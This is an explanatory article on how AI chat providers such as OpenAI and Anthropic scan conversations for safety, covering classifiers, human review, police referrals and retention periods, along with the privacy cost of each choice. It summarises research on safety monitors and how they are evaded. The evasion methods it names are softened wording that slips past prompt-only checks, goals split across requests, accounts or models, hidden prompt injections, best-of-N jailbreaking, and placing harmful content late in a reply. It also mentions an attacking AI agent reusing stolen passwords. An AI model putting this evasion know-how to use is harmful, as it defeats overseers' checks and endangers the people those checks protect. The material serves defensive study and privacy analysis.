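# Privacy and consent when AI providers monitor chat conversations for safety

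## How an AI provider monitors a conversation

Providers of AI chat services, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), check both users' messages and the model's replies for signs of planned violence, sexual exploitation of children, work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and users who may harm themselves. Software does most of the checking. People read far fewer conversations, usually after the software has flagged them, and providers occasionally pass a conversation to the police.

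Social networks have moderated content in roughly this way for years, but mostly content that users had chosen to publish. Chats with an AI model have no audience, and people use them to draft resignation letters, describe symptoms and complain about their families. Safety monitoring scans all of these conversations to find the rare one that raises a safety concern.

### One conversation, step by step

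In an invented example, Martin is a joiner whose business partner, Paul, has left and taken the clients. Martin writes to a chatbot that Paul has ruined him and is going to pay for it. The model answers sympathetically and suggests a lawyer. Martin then asks how to find out which evenings Paul works alone in the workshop, and the model offers a few ideas. In his third message, he asks what time it gets dark on Thursday.

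Encryption protects each message from eavesdroppers on its way to the provider, but it does not hide the text from the provider, whose model needs readable words to answer. While the model answers, other programs examine the same text. The main tool is a classifier, a model that scores text for a given kind of harm. Anthropic compares it to the labeller behind an email spam filter. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude and that several can run at once during the chat, each looking for one kind of harm. Uploaded images get an extra check called hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the file with fingerprints of known child abuse images.

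Running a large classifier over every exchange (one user message and the reply to it) takes a lot of computation, so a provider can screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The final version flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic, about one in 2,000. It was designed only to stop answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a flag blocks the reply, so the figure doesn't show how often software sends a conversation to a human reader.

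The system flags a conversation when its score crosses a threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tie the choice of threshold to the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time for. Because real threats are rare, even a classifier that catches most of them can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a real threat, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It produces about 1,090 flags. Its recall, the share of real threats that it flags, is 90 per cent, but its precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain a real threat, is about 8 per cent.

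A provider can act on a high score automatically, before any person knows of it. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. OpenAI sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing acute distress, to a different model, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

A flag can also affect storage. Martin has a consumer account, so the provider already stores his chat for a period that varies by company and product. When businesses use Anthropic's most capable models, Anthropic automatically deletes their text after a set time, but its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* makes an exception for text that its safety systems have flagged.

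Suppose the violence classifier flags Martin's third exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or refer the case for closer investigation. Reports from users and outsiders can also lead to a review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, may bring in employees when the result of its automated review is too uncertain.

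Martin's case is hard for the reviewer to judge. Martin has named a man, a place and, in effect, an hour, but he may only want to confront Paul away from the staff.

Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. OpenAI can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, and the user can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, so about 3 per cent of appeals succeeded. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total is a poor measure of how many people lost an account over something they wrote. The low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the bans were accurate or that Anthropic is reluctant to overturn its decisions.

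The most serious outcome is a referral, in which the provider reports a user to the police on its own initiative rather than in response to a legal demand. OpenAI makes a referral when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its reviewers can find such a risk even if the user has not specified a target, means and timing. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 in a post that gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In Florida, police arrested a woman over alleged threats against a sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, an automated system flagged her Claude chat, a person reviewed it, and law enforcement was then contacted. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covered it.

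### What the reply and the earlier turns add

A monitor that checked Martin's messages one at a time would find nothing concerning in the last one, because asking when it gets dark is an ordinary question.

Response-aware monitoring is safety checking that reads the model's replies together with the user's messages. The harm in an exchange depends largely on what the model supplied. If the model had refused to help Martin learn Paul's habits, his question would have been just as worrying, but the exchange would not have helped him. A reply can also clarify what a vague or coded question was asking for. In the tests in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), almost all of the best classifier's gain came from reading the reply, although the researchers had trained it with replies, so the comparison favored including them.

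Conversation context is the earlier turns, files and remembered facts that give a message its meaning. OpenAI argues that some risks appear only as a pattern, over one long conversation or several separate ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for this purpose, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI presents them as a way to make ChatGPT's answers more careful, which is a separate task from deciding whom to ban.

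Context can also clear a user of suspicion. Another invented user, Ines, pastes in a chapter of her crime novel and asks whether the burglar is too likeable. She later asks how a man could get into a workshop at night without the owner hearing him. Read alone, that last question is more alarming than anything Martin wrote, but the earlier messages show that it is about her novel. A criminologist who uploads threatening letters to sort them by type would set off the same classifiers for an equally innocent reason.

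OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users tried to get forbidden sexual material about children by calling it fiction or roleplay, so a monitor that let through anything labelled a story would be easy to fool. Earlier turns in the conversation make one interpretation more likely than another, but the reviewer can still guess wrong.

### Who is involved

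Martin is a consumer with his own account, and he accepted the provider's terms himself. If his employer had given him the account, the employer would be the business customer and its contract would govern his chats. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, does not apply to accounts set up by an employer or to other companies' apps that run on Anthropic's commercial services. In those cases Anthropic handles the data on the customer's behalf. The employer and the provider may then both be able to read an employee's chats, under a contract he never saw. Similarly, when OpenAI catches an app's user trying to create or upload child abuse material, it notifies the app's developer, who can ban that user.

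A cloud host often stands between the provider and the business customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the text that Anthropic requires customers to retain stays in the host's environment. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes another group, contractors whom OpenAI pays to read users' chats.

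The monitoring is supposed to protect Paul, who has never used the service. The provider now holds a description of his quarrel, his workplace and his evenings, written by a man who hates him. Paul didn't agree to this and will probably never learn of it. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* notes that Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but Paul has no reason to look for it.

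### Four promises that people confuse

When a provider calls a chat private, it may mean that it does not store the text, that its staff do not read it, that it does not train models on it, or that it does not disclose it to anyone else. A provider can keep one of these promises without making the others.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), which is offered to businesses, the provider does not store prompts and replies after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images flagged as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. Text still passes through safety classifiers even when it is not stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic from customers with ZDR.

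Software scans the text of conversations and gives it a score or a label. A human reviewer opens far fewer conversations but understands them, may recognise a name, and remembers what they read. Anthropic says that by default its employees cannot open consumer conversations, except when a user consents to share one as feedback or when the company needs to enforce its usage policy. This promise covers only human reading. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that text a company's employees cannot see may still be visible to its systems. Automated scanning can matter even to people who only mind a person reading their chats, because the score helps decide which conversations a person opens. A classifier can also change or block an answer with no person involved.

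The privacy promise users see most often is about training, because the settings include a switch for it. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, but it may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal safety models. A provider can also store a chat on its servers without ever using it for training.

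No provider can rule out disclosing text it holds, because a court can demand it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never stored their data. The storage promise is therefore the strongest of the four, because a company cannot later read, train on or hand over text it no longer has.

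### The trade-off

More context can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. It also puts more private text within reach of machines, staff, thieves and courts.

A system can connect Martin's question about nightfall with his threat only if it still has the threat, or at least a note of it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storage on these grounds, saying that checking each interaction separately and discarding it at once will miss misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. The argument is sound but incomplete, because stored conversations are also useful to other people, including data thieves, whatever the provider's reason for keeping them.

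Engineers are trying to make safety checks less dependent on people reading conversations. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argues that encryption and protected computing environments can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. Tetali names appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Appeals are difficult because someone has to look at what the user wrote.

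The same goes for false alarms. Anthropic says that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing mistaken flags. To clear Ines, a reviewer has to open her manuscript, along with anything else she told the chatbot along the way. If real threats are as rare as in the example above, most of the conversations that reviewers open will belong to people like her. A reviewer who reads further back to be fair to them also sees more of their private lives.

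## How much of the conversation the monitor reads

A safety check can read only the user's prompt, only the model's reply, one exchange, or the whole conversation. It can also compare many conversations and accounts. Martin's question about nightfall looks worrying only next to his earlier threat. If he had made that threat in a separate conversation last week, or from his wife's account, even a check on the whole current conversation would miss the threat.

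### The prompt alone

A check on the prompt runs before the model writes anything, so it is quick and can block an openly harmful request with little computation. It reads less text than a check on both the prompt and the response, but all of that text comes from the user, including any medical letter or family email they have pasted in.

A monitor that reads only the prompt depends heavily on wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and worded each in three ways, from blunt to indirect, keeping the same aim. The model Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Four classifiers that read only the prompt flagged fewer requests when the wording was indirect. The weakest, Llama Guard 3, flagged 94 per cent of the blunt versions and 15 per cent of the indirect ones. Gemma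 4 refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Of these, the best classifier missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Despite the softer wording, two automated graders both found a harmful answer to 297 of the 344.

A prompt check is therefore most reliable on requests the model would have refused anyway. Better training can partly fix this. When Karne trained one classifier on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its recall on the requests the model answers rose from 24 to 89 per cent.

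Checks that read only the prompt also flag people who got no harmful help. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tested seven small open models on 6,000 prompts. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but at least 93 per cent of the replies to those prompts were safe. Only 509 prompts got a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 got one from all seven. Some of this mismatch comes from how "malicious" was defined, because many of the labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions, which don't always involve a request for anything dangerous.

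The effect on precision matters more for privacy. For four of the five classifiers in that study, fewer than half of the flagged exchanges were harmful when the classifier read the prompt alone. With the reply included, the share rose to between 58 and 64 per cent. If staff review flagged exchanges, letting the classifier read the reply as well could mean they open fewer innocent people's chats.

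### One exchange

Anthropic's earlier defence against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for prompts and a separate one for replies. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that made little sense without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that scores the prompt and then, as the model writes its reply, keeps scoring the reply in the context of the prompt. They call it an exchange classifier, although it can also take earlier turns into account.

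This table compares four systems. A serious breach here is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
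| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The separate classifiers had 13 breaches and the first exchange classifier had 2, which are small enough numbers for chance to affect the comparison. But the three systems that read the reply in context had a combined 8 breaches in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A real improvement is therefore likely, even though the test questions and the testers' rewards changed between tests. The exchange classifier also refused about half as much real traffic as the separate classifiers, so its extra security did not come from blocking more people.

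The first stage of the final system is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the chat model already produces as it reads and writes. A separate classifier then reads only the 5.5 per cent of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious. The system checks the rest without passing the text to a second model, which slightly improves privacy and greatly reduces computing costs. Probes can miss soft wording. Two that Karne tested missed 259 and 270 of the 344 softened requests, though they had to assess each request before the chat model had replied.

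Monitoring software may not need to read the whole reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, classifiers given the first 30 per cent of a reply reached roughly 85 to 95 per cent of their full performance. A user who knew where the check stopped could try to evade it by asking for the harmful part to come last.

A check limited to one exchange exposes only a question and its answer, which may be enough to detect dangerous information. It misses anything that depends on earlier turns, such as Martin's threat or Ines's novel.

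### The whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark around two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides an instruction in content such as an email or a web page, and the assistant obeys it while working for an innocent user.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and web search. For the decomposition attacks, the researchers took 582 harmful goals from an existing dataset that splits each goal into 3 to 13 requests, and added 583 harmless tasks with the same structure. Gemma 4 wrote the assistant's side of every transcript and made up the tools' output. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful transcript by mixing in requests from a harmless one. For the injection attacks,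 they cut off recorded agent runs soon after the hidden instruction arrived and had Gemma continue them. The assistant obeys the instruction in 1,881 of the resulting 2,828 transcripts and ignores it in the rest.

Another 1,644 transcripts are "refusal twins", which copy a harmful decomposition transcript up to some point and then have the assistant decline to go on. Each of 548 transcripts has three twins. The assistant refuses at its first harmful step in one, at the final goal in another, and somewhere in between in the third. The twins show whether a monitor responds to what the assistant does or only to how alarming the conversation sounds.

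The researchers tested 17 monitors, of which 14 were general-purpose models with different instructions and three were versions of ready-made safety classifiers. Each monitor worked through a transcript step by step, as it would in live use. The table shows five of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall is measured with each monitor flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

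| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition AUC | Decomposition recall | Injection AUC | Injection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message | The assistant's action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| User messages and tool output | The aim of the requests | 0.945 | 94% | 0.511 | No usable threshold |
| The whole history | The aim of the requests | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
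| The whole history | The assistant's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotations from the history | How suspicious the assistant is | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

For monitors that judged the assistant's action, reading the full history raised recall on decomposition attacks from 78 to 94 per cent. The benefit extended beyond Gemma. On all nine models tested with both designs, a monitor that read the history and judged the aim of the requests had a higher AUC on these attacks than one that read only the current message. None of the 17 monitors read exactly one exchange, so some of the gain may come from the latest user message rather than older ones.

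In detecting injection attacks, what the monitor judged mattered more than how much it read. Two monitors in the table read the same full history. The one that judged the aim of the requests did barely better than chance, because the harmless transcripts also contain the malicious instruction, which the assistant ignores. It gave its highest possible score to 63 per cent of the harmless transcripts. In a real service, those would be the chats of people who had merely received a malicious email. The monitor that judged the assistant's current action almost never made this mistake. A provider troubled by false alarms should therefore check what its monitor is judging before giving it more private text.

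The monitor in the last row uses two models. One reads the whole history and picks out at least five quotations, and the other judges only those quotations and the user's first message. This monitor did about as well as the ones that judged the full text. Pramod and colleagues did not try this with human reviewers, but a provider could test whether its staff can clear most flags by reading only extracts. The extracts would need to include the innocent context in a case like Ines's.

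The benchmark also measures timing. A flag counts as timely if it comes between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On decomposition attacks, even the best monitor flagged only half of the transcripts on time, mostly because monitors flagged too early, during the preparation. Reading the full history did not improve timing when the researchers set thresholds on separate transcripts from those used for scoring. The monitor with the full history then flagged 26 per cent on time, compared with 33 per cent for the one with only the current message. The full history had appeared to help, with 43 per cent against 33, when the same transcripts were used for both setting thresholds and scoring. The full history still improved recall with the separate thresholds.

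More history also led to more flags on the refusal twins. When the assistant refused at the first harmful step, the Gemma monitor that read only the current message flagged 28 per cent of the twins. With the full history, the monitor that judged actions flagged 47 per cent and the one that judged aims flagged 95 per cent. The monitor that judged aims gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. The users had asked for parts of something harmful, so there was some reason to flag these transcripts. But the assistant stopped before doing anything the researchers counted as harmful, and each flag could lead a reviewer to read the conversation.

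These transcripts are invented agent tasks, very different from the way people confide in a chatbot, and one model wrote nearly all of the assistant's lines. The scores also allow a false-alarm rate of up to 10 per cent, far more than a large chat service could handle. With a limit of 2 per cent, five of the six main results on Gemma had no usable threshold. The benchmark is good evidence that context helps reveal split-up requests, but we can't infer much from it about how many ordinary users a full-history monitor would flag.

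Research on chats between people supports letting a monitor read messages in context. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the gaming platform into conversations of 50 lines, because the same message can be innocent in one conversation and part of grooming in another. It kept the conversations short partly because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. A provider could therefore expose a year of someone's chats to its monitor and still miss a message that signals harm.

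Long conversations are also harder to judge consistently. In *MUSE* (2026), a safety classifier and an automated judge agreed on 98 per cent of single exchanges but only 62 per cent of turns taken from longer attacks. Some of the drop may have arisen because the two did not read exactly the same text in the longer attacks, and these figures do not measure how often either was correct. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a flag on a long conversation as conclusive.

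The classifier in *Safety Nudges* (2026) receives the conversation history as background, but its instructions allow it to flag only problems in the current exchange. This prevents one regrettable remark from triggering a new flag at every later turn. The classifier still reads all the history it receives, though, and each flag must quote the words that caused it, so the alert includes some of the conversation.

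### Many conversations and accounts

Someone who knows that a provider reads whole conversations can split a harmful project across several conversations or accounts. A check that compares accounts could detect that ten new users are each asking for one part of the same fraud. Pramod and colleagues name misuse spread across sessions as the natural next step for their work, but their benchmark has no examples of it. There is therefore less evidence to support monitoring across conversations or accounts than to support reading a single conversation.

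Their survey of related work describes a study by Hills and colleagues in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious developments caught it. If this carries over to chat, a provider might learn more from short notes on warning signs than from rereading old conversations in full. But a note that a user once threatened his former partner is still sensitive, and it lacks the detail that might later explain the threat.

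Monitoring across conversations exposes the most. It can link questions about an illness, a divorce and a dispute at work that a person had kept in separate chats. It can also reveal that an anonymous account and a named one belong to the same person. It requires the provider to store some data between conversations.

Even so, no provider can see everything a person does with AI. Jones and colleagues, whom Pramod and colleagues also cite, showed that a person can give the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker one. If different companies run the two models, neither company sees the whole plan, however much of its own conversations it reads.

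### The reply alone

A monitor can also read less by leaving out the user's side of the conversation. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose this for psychological harm. They argue that a monitor can observe how the model behaves but cannot detect whether a conversation is hurting someone, because that depends on the person's circumstances and the harm may take many conversations to emerge.

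The Microsoft researchers chose eight kinds of behaviour. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions. The other four are encouraging the user to stay for the model's sake, presenting itself as better than human company, promising always to agree with the user, and helping the user invade someone else's privacy.

To train their detectors, they wrote prompts meant to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 replies from several models. Automated judges labelled every reply for all eight behaviours, and a human annotator who checked 2,959 of the labels agreed with about 92 per cent. The judges based each label on the reply but could consult earlier turns to settle exceptions. In the best detector, a simple classifier screens each reply, and a language model then confirms or rejects what the classifier flags. On replies the annotator had labelled,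 this detector averaged 86 per cent precision and 76 per cent recall across the eight behaviours.

The researchers then ran the detectors on about 10,000 real chatbot replies from WildChat, a public collection. The combined detector flagged 1.5 per cent of them and needed 97 per cent fewer calls to the language model than having the model judge every reply. The language model alone flagged only 0.4 per cent. The two rates are hard to reconcile, because the combined detector is supposed to flag only replies that the language model has confirmed. Another test used 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. After one of the behaviours appeared, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear again in the next reply. A provider could therefore follow a worsening conversation by keeping the labels and discarding the text.

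Akpinar and colleagues make four proposals for protecting privacy:

- Score only the AI's replies, and leave the user's messages out.
- Test the detectors on synthetic and outside data, so that staff do not routinely read live conversations.
- Encrypt the results, restrict access to them, and keep them only for as long as the monitoring needs them.
- Never treat a detection as proof that a user has come to harm, or use it to judge a particular user.

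Scoring only the replies, as proposed, protects users' privacy less than it seems to, because replies often repeat what the user said. A sympathetic answer to Martin might begin by saying how hard it must be to lose his clients to Paul. Anyone who read only that sentence would know about the quarrel and who was in it. Akpinar and colleagues do not measure how much of users' information the replies repeat.

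The misuse benchmark gives indirect evidence of how much the assistant's messages reveal about the user. The monitor that read only the assistant's current message still caught 78 per cent of decomposition attacks, which it could do only because those messages revealed much of what the user wanted. Agents describe each step before they take it, so their messages probably reveal more than an ordinary chatbot's. But chatbots also summarise a user's problem before they answer, especially when the subject is painful. A reply that helps someone spy on another person may well contain that person's details.

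Reading only the model's replies leaves out pasted documents and anything else the model doesn't repeat. This suits monitoring for harm that comes from the model's own conduct, but it is a poor way to catch dangerous users, because a bland reply to a threat may contain no trace of it, and a coded answer may mean nothing without the question. The other three proposals may protect people more, since they limit who sees a result and what anyone can do with it, regardless of how much the software has read.

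### What people disclose

How much privacy people lose under each scope depends on what they tell chatbots. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in 2024. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of them gave usable answers about their habits. Half of these regular users said they removed sensitive information from what they typed. Most said they did not share sensitive data, though a few admitted to sharing things like passwords. Most did not know that companies could use their chats to train models.

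These answers are only partly reassuring, because the survey asked about types of data such as passwords, phone numbers, bank details and sexual orientation. Someone could avoid sharing all of these and still describe a parent's dementia or a custody fight. People may also not count a question about a rash as sharing health data. Grosse and Ebert mention an earlier survey in which users said they rarely gave chatbots information about their health, but that survey also relied on self-reporting.

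Chat logs would be better evidence than memory, but the available collections are skewed. WildChat's publishers filter it for personal information, so a count of sensitive chats in the released data would probably be too low. Akpinar and colleagues also used conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had chosen to post on Reddit, and people may well hold back the chats that embarrass them most. Neither collection can show how often health, legal or family matters come up in ordinary use. A provider cannot assume that such chats are rare or tell in advance which ones they are, so if it wants to protect them, it has to limit what its monitors read in every chat.

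### Reading the least that suffices

A provider could limit each check to reading only as much as it needs for the harm in question. That could mean minimizing the amount of text that software scans or the number of chats that people open, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, software that also scans the AI's reply reads more text but can flag fewer innocent chats. A sensible rule would prioritize limiting human reading.

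When harm comes from the model's own conduct, such as telling a lonely user that it misses them, the monitor usually needs to read only the model's reply. The provider can correct the model without knowing who the user was.

Detecting known images of child abuse requires reading even less, because hash matching does not use the conversation's text. When a user asks the model to write sexual material about children, the monitor can often detect it from that exchange alone, since the reply contains the forbidden text. Detecting grooming may require earlier turns, because a request for help with a friendly message to a 12-year-old can look innocent until those turns show what the sender wants.

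It also makes sense for the monitor to start with a single exchange when checking for weapons of mass destruction, and the evidence for this approach is strongest here. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who receives them, so the monitor rarely needs much information about the user. It needs earlier turns mainly when someone splits the request across several messages.

Fraud and cyberattacks justify reading more of the conversation. Drafting an email to staff, setting up an account and collecting the replies are normal office work, but together they can be a scheme to steal passwords. The benchmark supports letting software read the whole conversation in these cases, provided that it judges what the assistant is actually doing. Routinely comparing accounts is harder to justify. A provider could reserve it for cases with some sign of coordination, such as several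 accounts using the same unusual text.

When monitoring for violence, the provider could read more of a conversation in stages. Software would score each exchange and check earlier turns only if that exchange looked worrying. This would work for Martin, whose first message was a threat, and would help clear Ines before a person had to read her manuscript. It would miss someone who never wrote a message that was alarming by itself. To catch that person, the software would have to follow every conversation from the start, or keep a running score, for a very small number of cases.

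A check for self-harm has to include the user's words, because a calm reply from the model may not reveal what prompted it. It may also need the whole conversation, since despair can build over many messages. But software can make the next answer more careful, or suggest a helpline, without showing the conversation to anyone. A provider that follows the rule would bring in a person only when the danger seemed immediate and a better answer from the model was unlikely to be enough.

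## How long conversations are kept

The retention period is the time a provider keeps prompts and replies before deleting them. Safety is one reason to keep them, and another is that users expect to be able to reopen old chats. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes "abuse monitoring logs", which hold prompts, replies and classifier results for safety checks, from "application state", which is the data a feature needs to store in order to work. A customer who turns off abuse monitoring logs may still have text stored as application state.

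### Current periods

The table below draws on several sources. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business accounts and the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. The periods for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The minimum for business workspaces comes from ChatGPT's listing in Slack's app directory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers Gemini's consumer apps, and Google warns that work and school accounts may have different terms.

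The Google business and Microsoft rows cover only those companies' sale of Anthropic's Covered Models. Because these models are so capable, Anthropic requires by default that their usage data be stored for safety checks. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| Service | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary or incognito chats | Flagged chats and scores | Source and date |
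|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes them; training copies up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | – | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Anthropic, undated |
| Claude, business apps | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Anthropic, before June 9, 2026 |
| Claude, API | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for Covered Models | – | – | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Anthropic, before June 9, 2026; Covered Models: Anthropic, November 9, 2026 |
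| Claude, ZDR | No storage with older models; Covered Models only for eligible customers, for a limited time | – | – | – | Anthropic, November 9, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | – | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, business workspaces | Employer decides, 90 days or more | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | – | Slack, undated; temporary chats: OpenAI, November 2026 |
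| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in safety logs; longer for some features | – | – | Up to 30 days in the same logs, with exceptions | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | No storage, with exceptions | – | – | Images of suspected child abuse, no stated limit | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months unless the user changes it | – | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Google, August 10, 2026 |
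| Google Cloud, Covered Models | At least 30 days; ZDR as for Claude | – | – | Longer during a safety investigation | Anthropic, November 9, 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, Covered Models | At least 30 days; ZDR as for Claude | – | – | Longer during a safety investigation | Anthropic, November 9, 2026 |

For most consumers, the largest store of conversations is their own chat history. Someone who never deletes anything from Claude or ChatGPT leaves years of conversations on the company's servers, whatever its rules on keeping conversations for safety. Google deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

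Providers may keep temporary chats for days or weeks. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. An employer with an Enterprise account can retrieve its employees' temporary chats for the same 30 days, even if the employer has set a different retention period for everything else. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and its reviewers may read them to protect Google, its users or the public.

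Anthropic publishes limits of two years for flagged text and seven years for safety scores, but it also reserves the right to keep chats for as long as it needs to combat violations, so these limits are not absolute. OpenAI may keep API logs beyond 30 days where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, and it gives no maximum.

Both of Anthropic's limits apply when software flags a conversation. If a classifier mistakes Ines's burglary scene for a real plan, Anthropic may keep her chapter for two years, and it does not say in its notices whether that period ends if a reviewer clears her. A provider could fix this by returning cleared conversations to the ordinary retention schedule.

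### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until June 2026, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use any generally available Claude model without Anthropic storing its prompts or the model's replies. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It required that every prompt and reply on both models be stored for 30 days, whichever company's cloud the customer used. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in August and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

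Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may look like a clumsy question, but hundreds from the same account are hard to explain innocently. Anthropic also names state espionage and data extortion, in which the separate steps can resemble ordinary technical work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the company's September threat report in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

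OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The two companies disagreed over whether the provider itself had to store the text.

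The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, using the new models overrode any existing ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Organisations could still keep ZDR for older models by using separate workspaces. For example, a bank could let one team use Fable 5 in a workspace with storage while its other teams used an older model in a workspace without storage.

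The change was greatest on Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to sell access to other companies' models. Text sent to earlier models had stayed inside AWS, and the companies that made those models never saw it. To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting that sent their prompts and replies to Anthropic, where staff could review them. AWS said in its launch post that the data would leave its security boundary.

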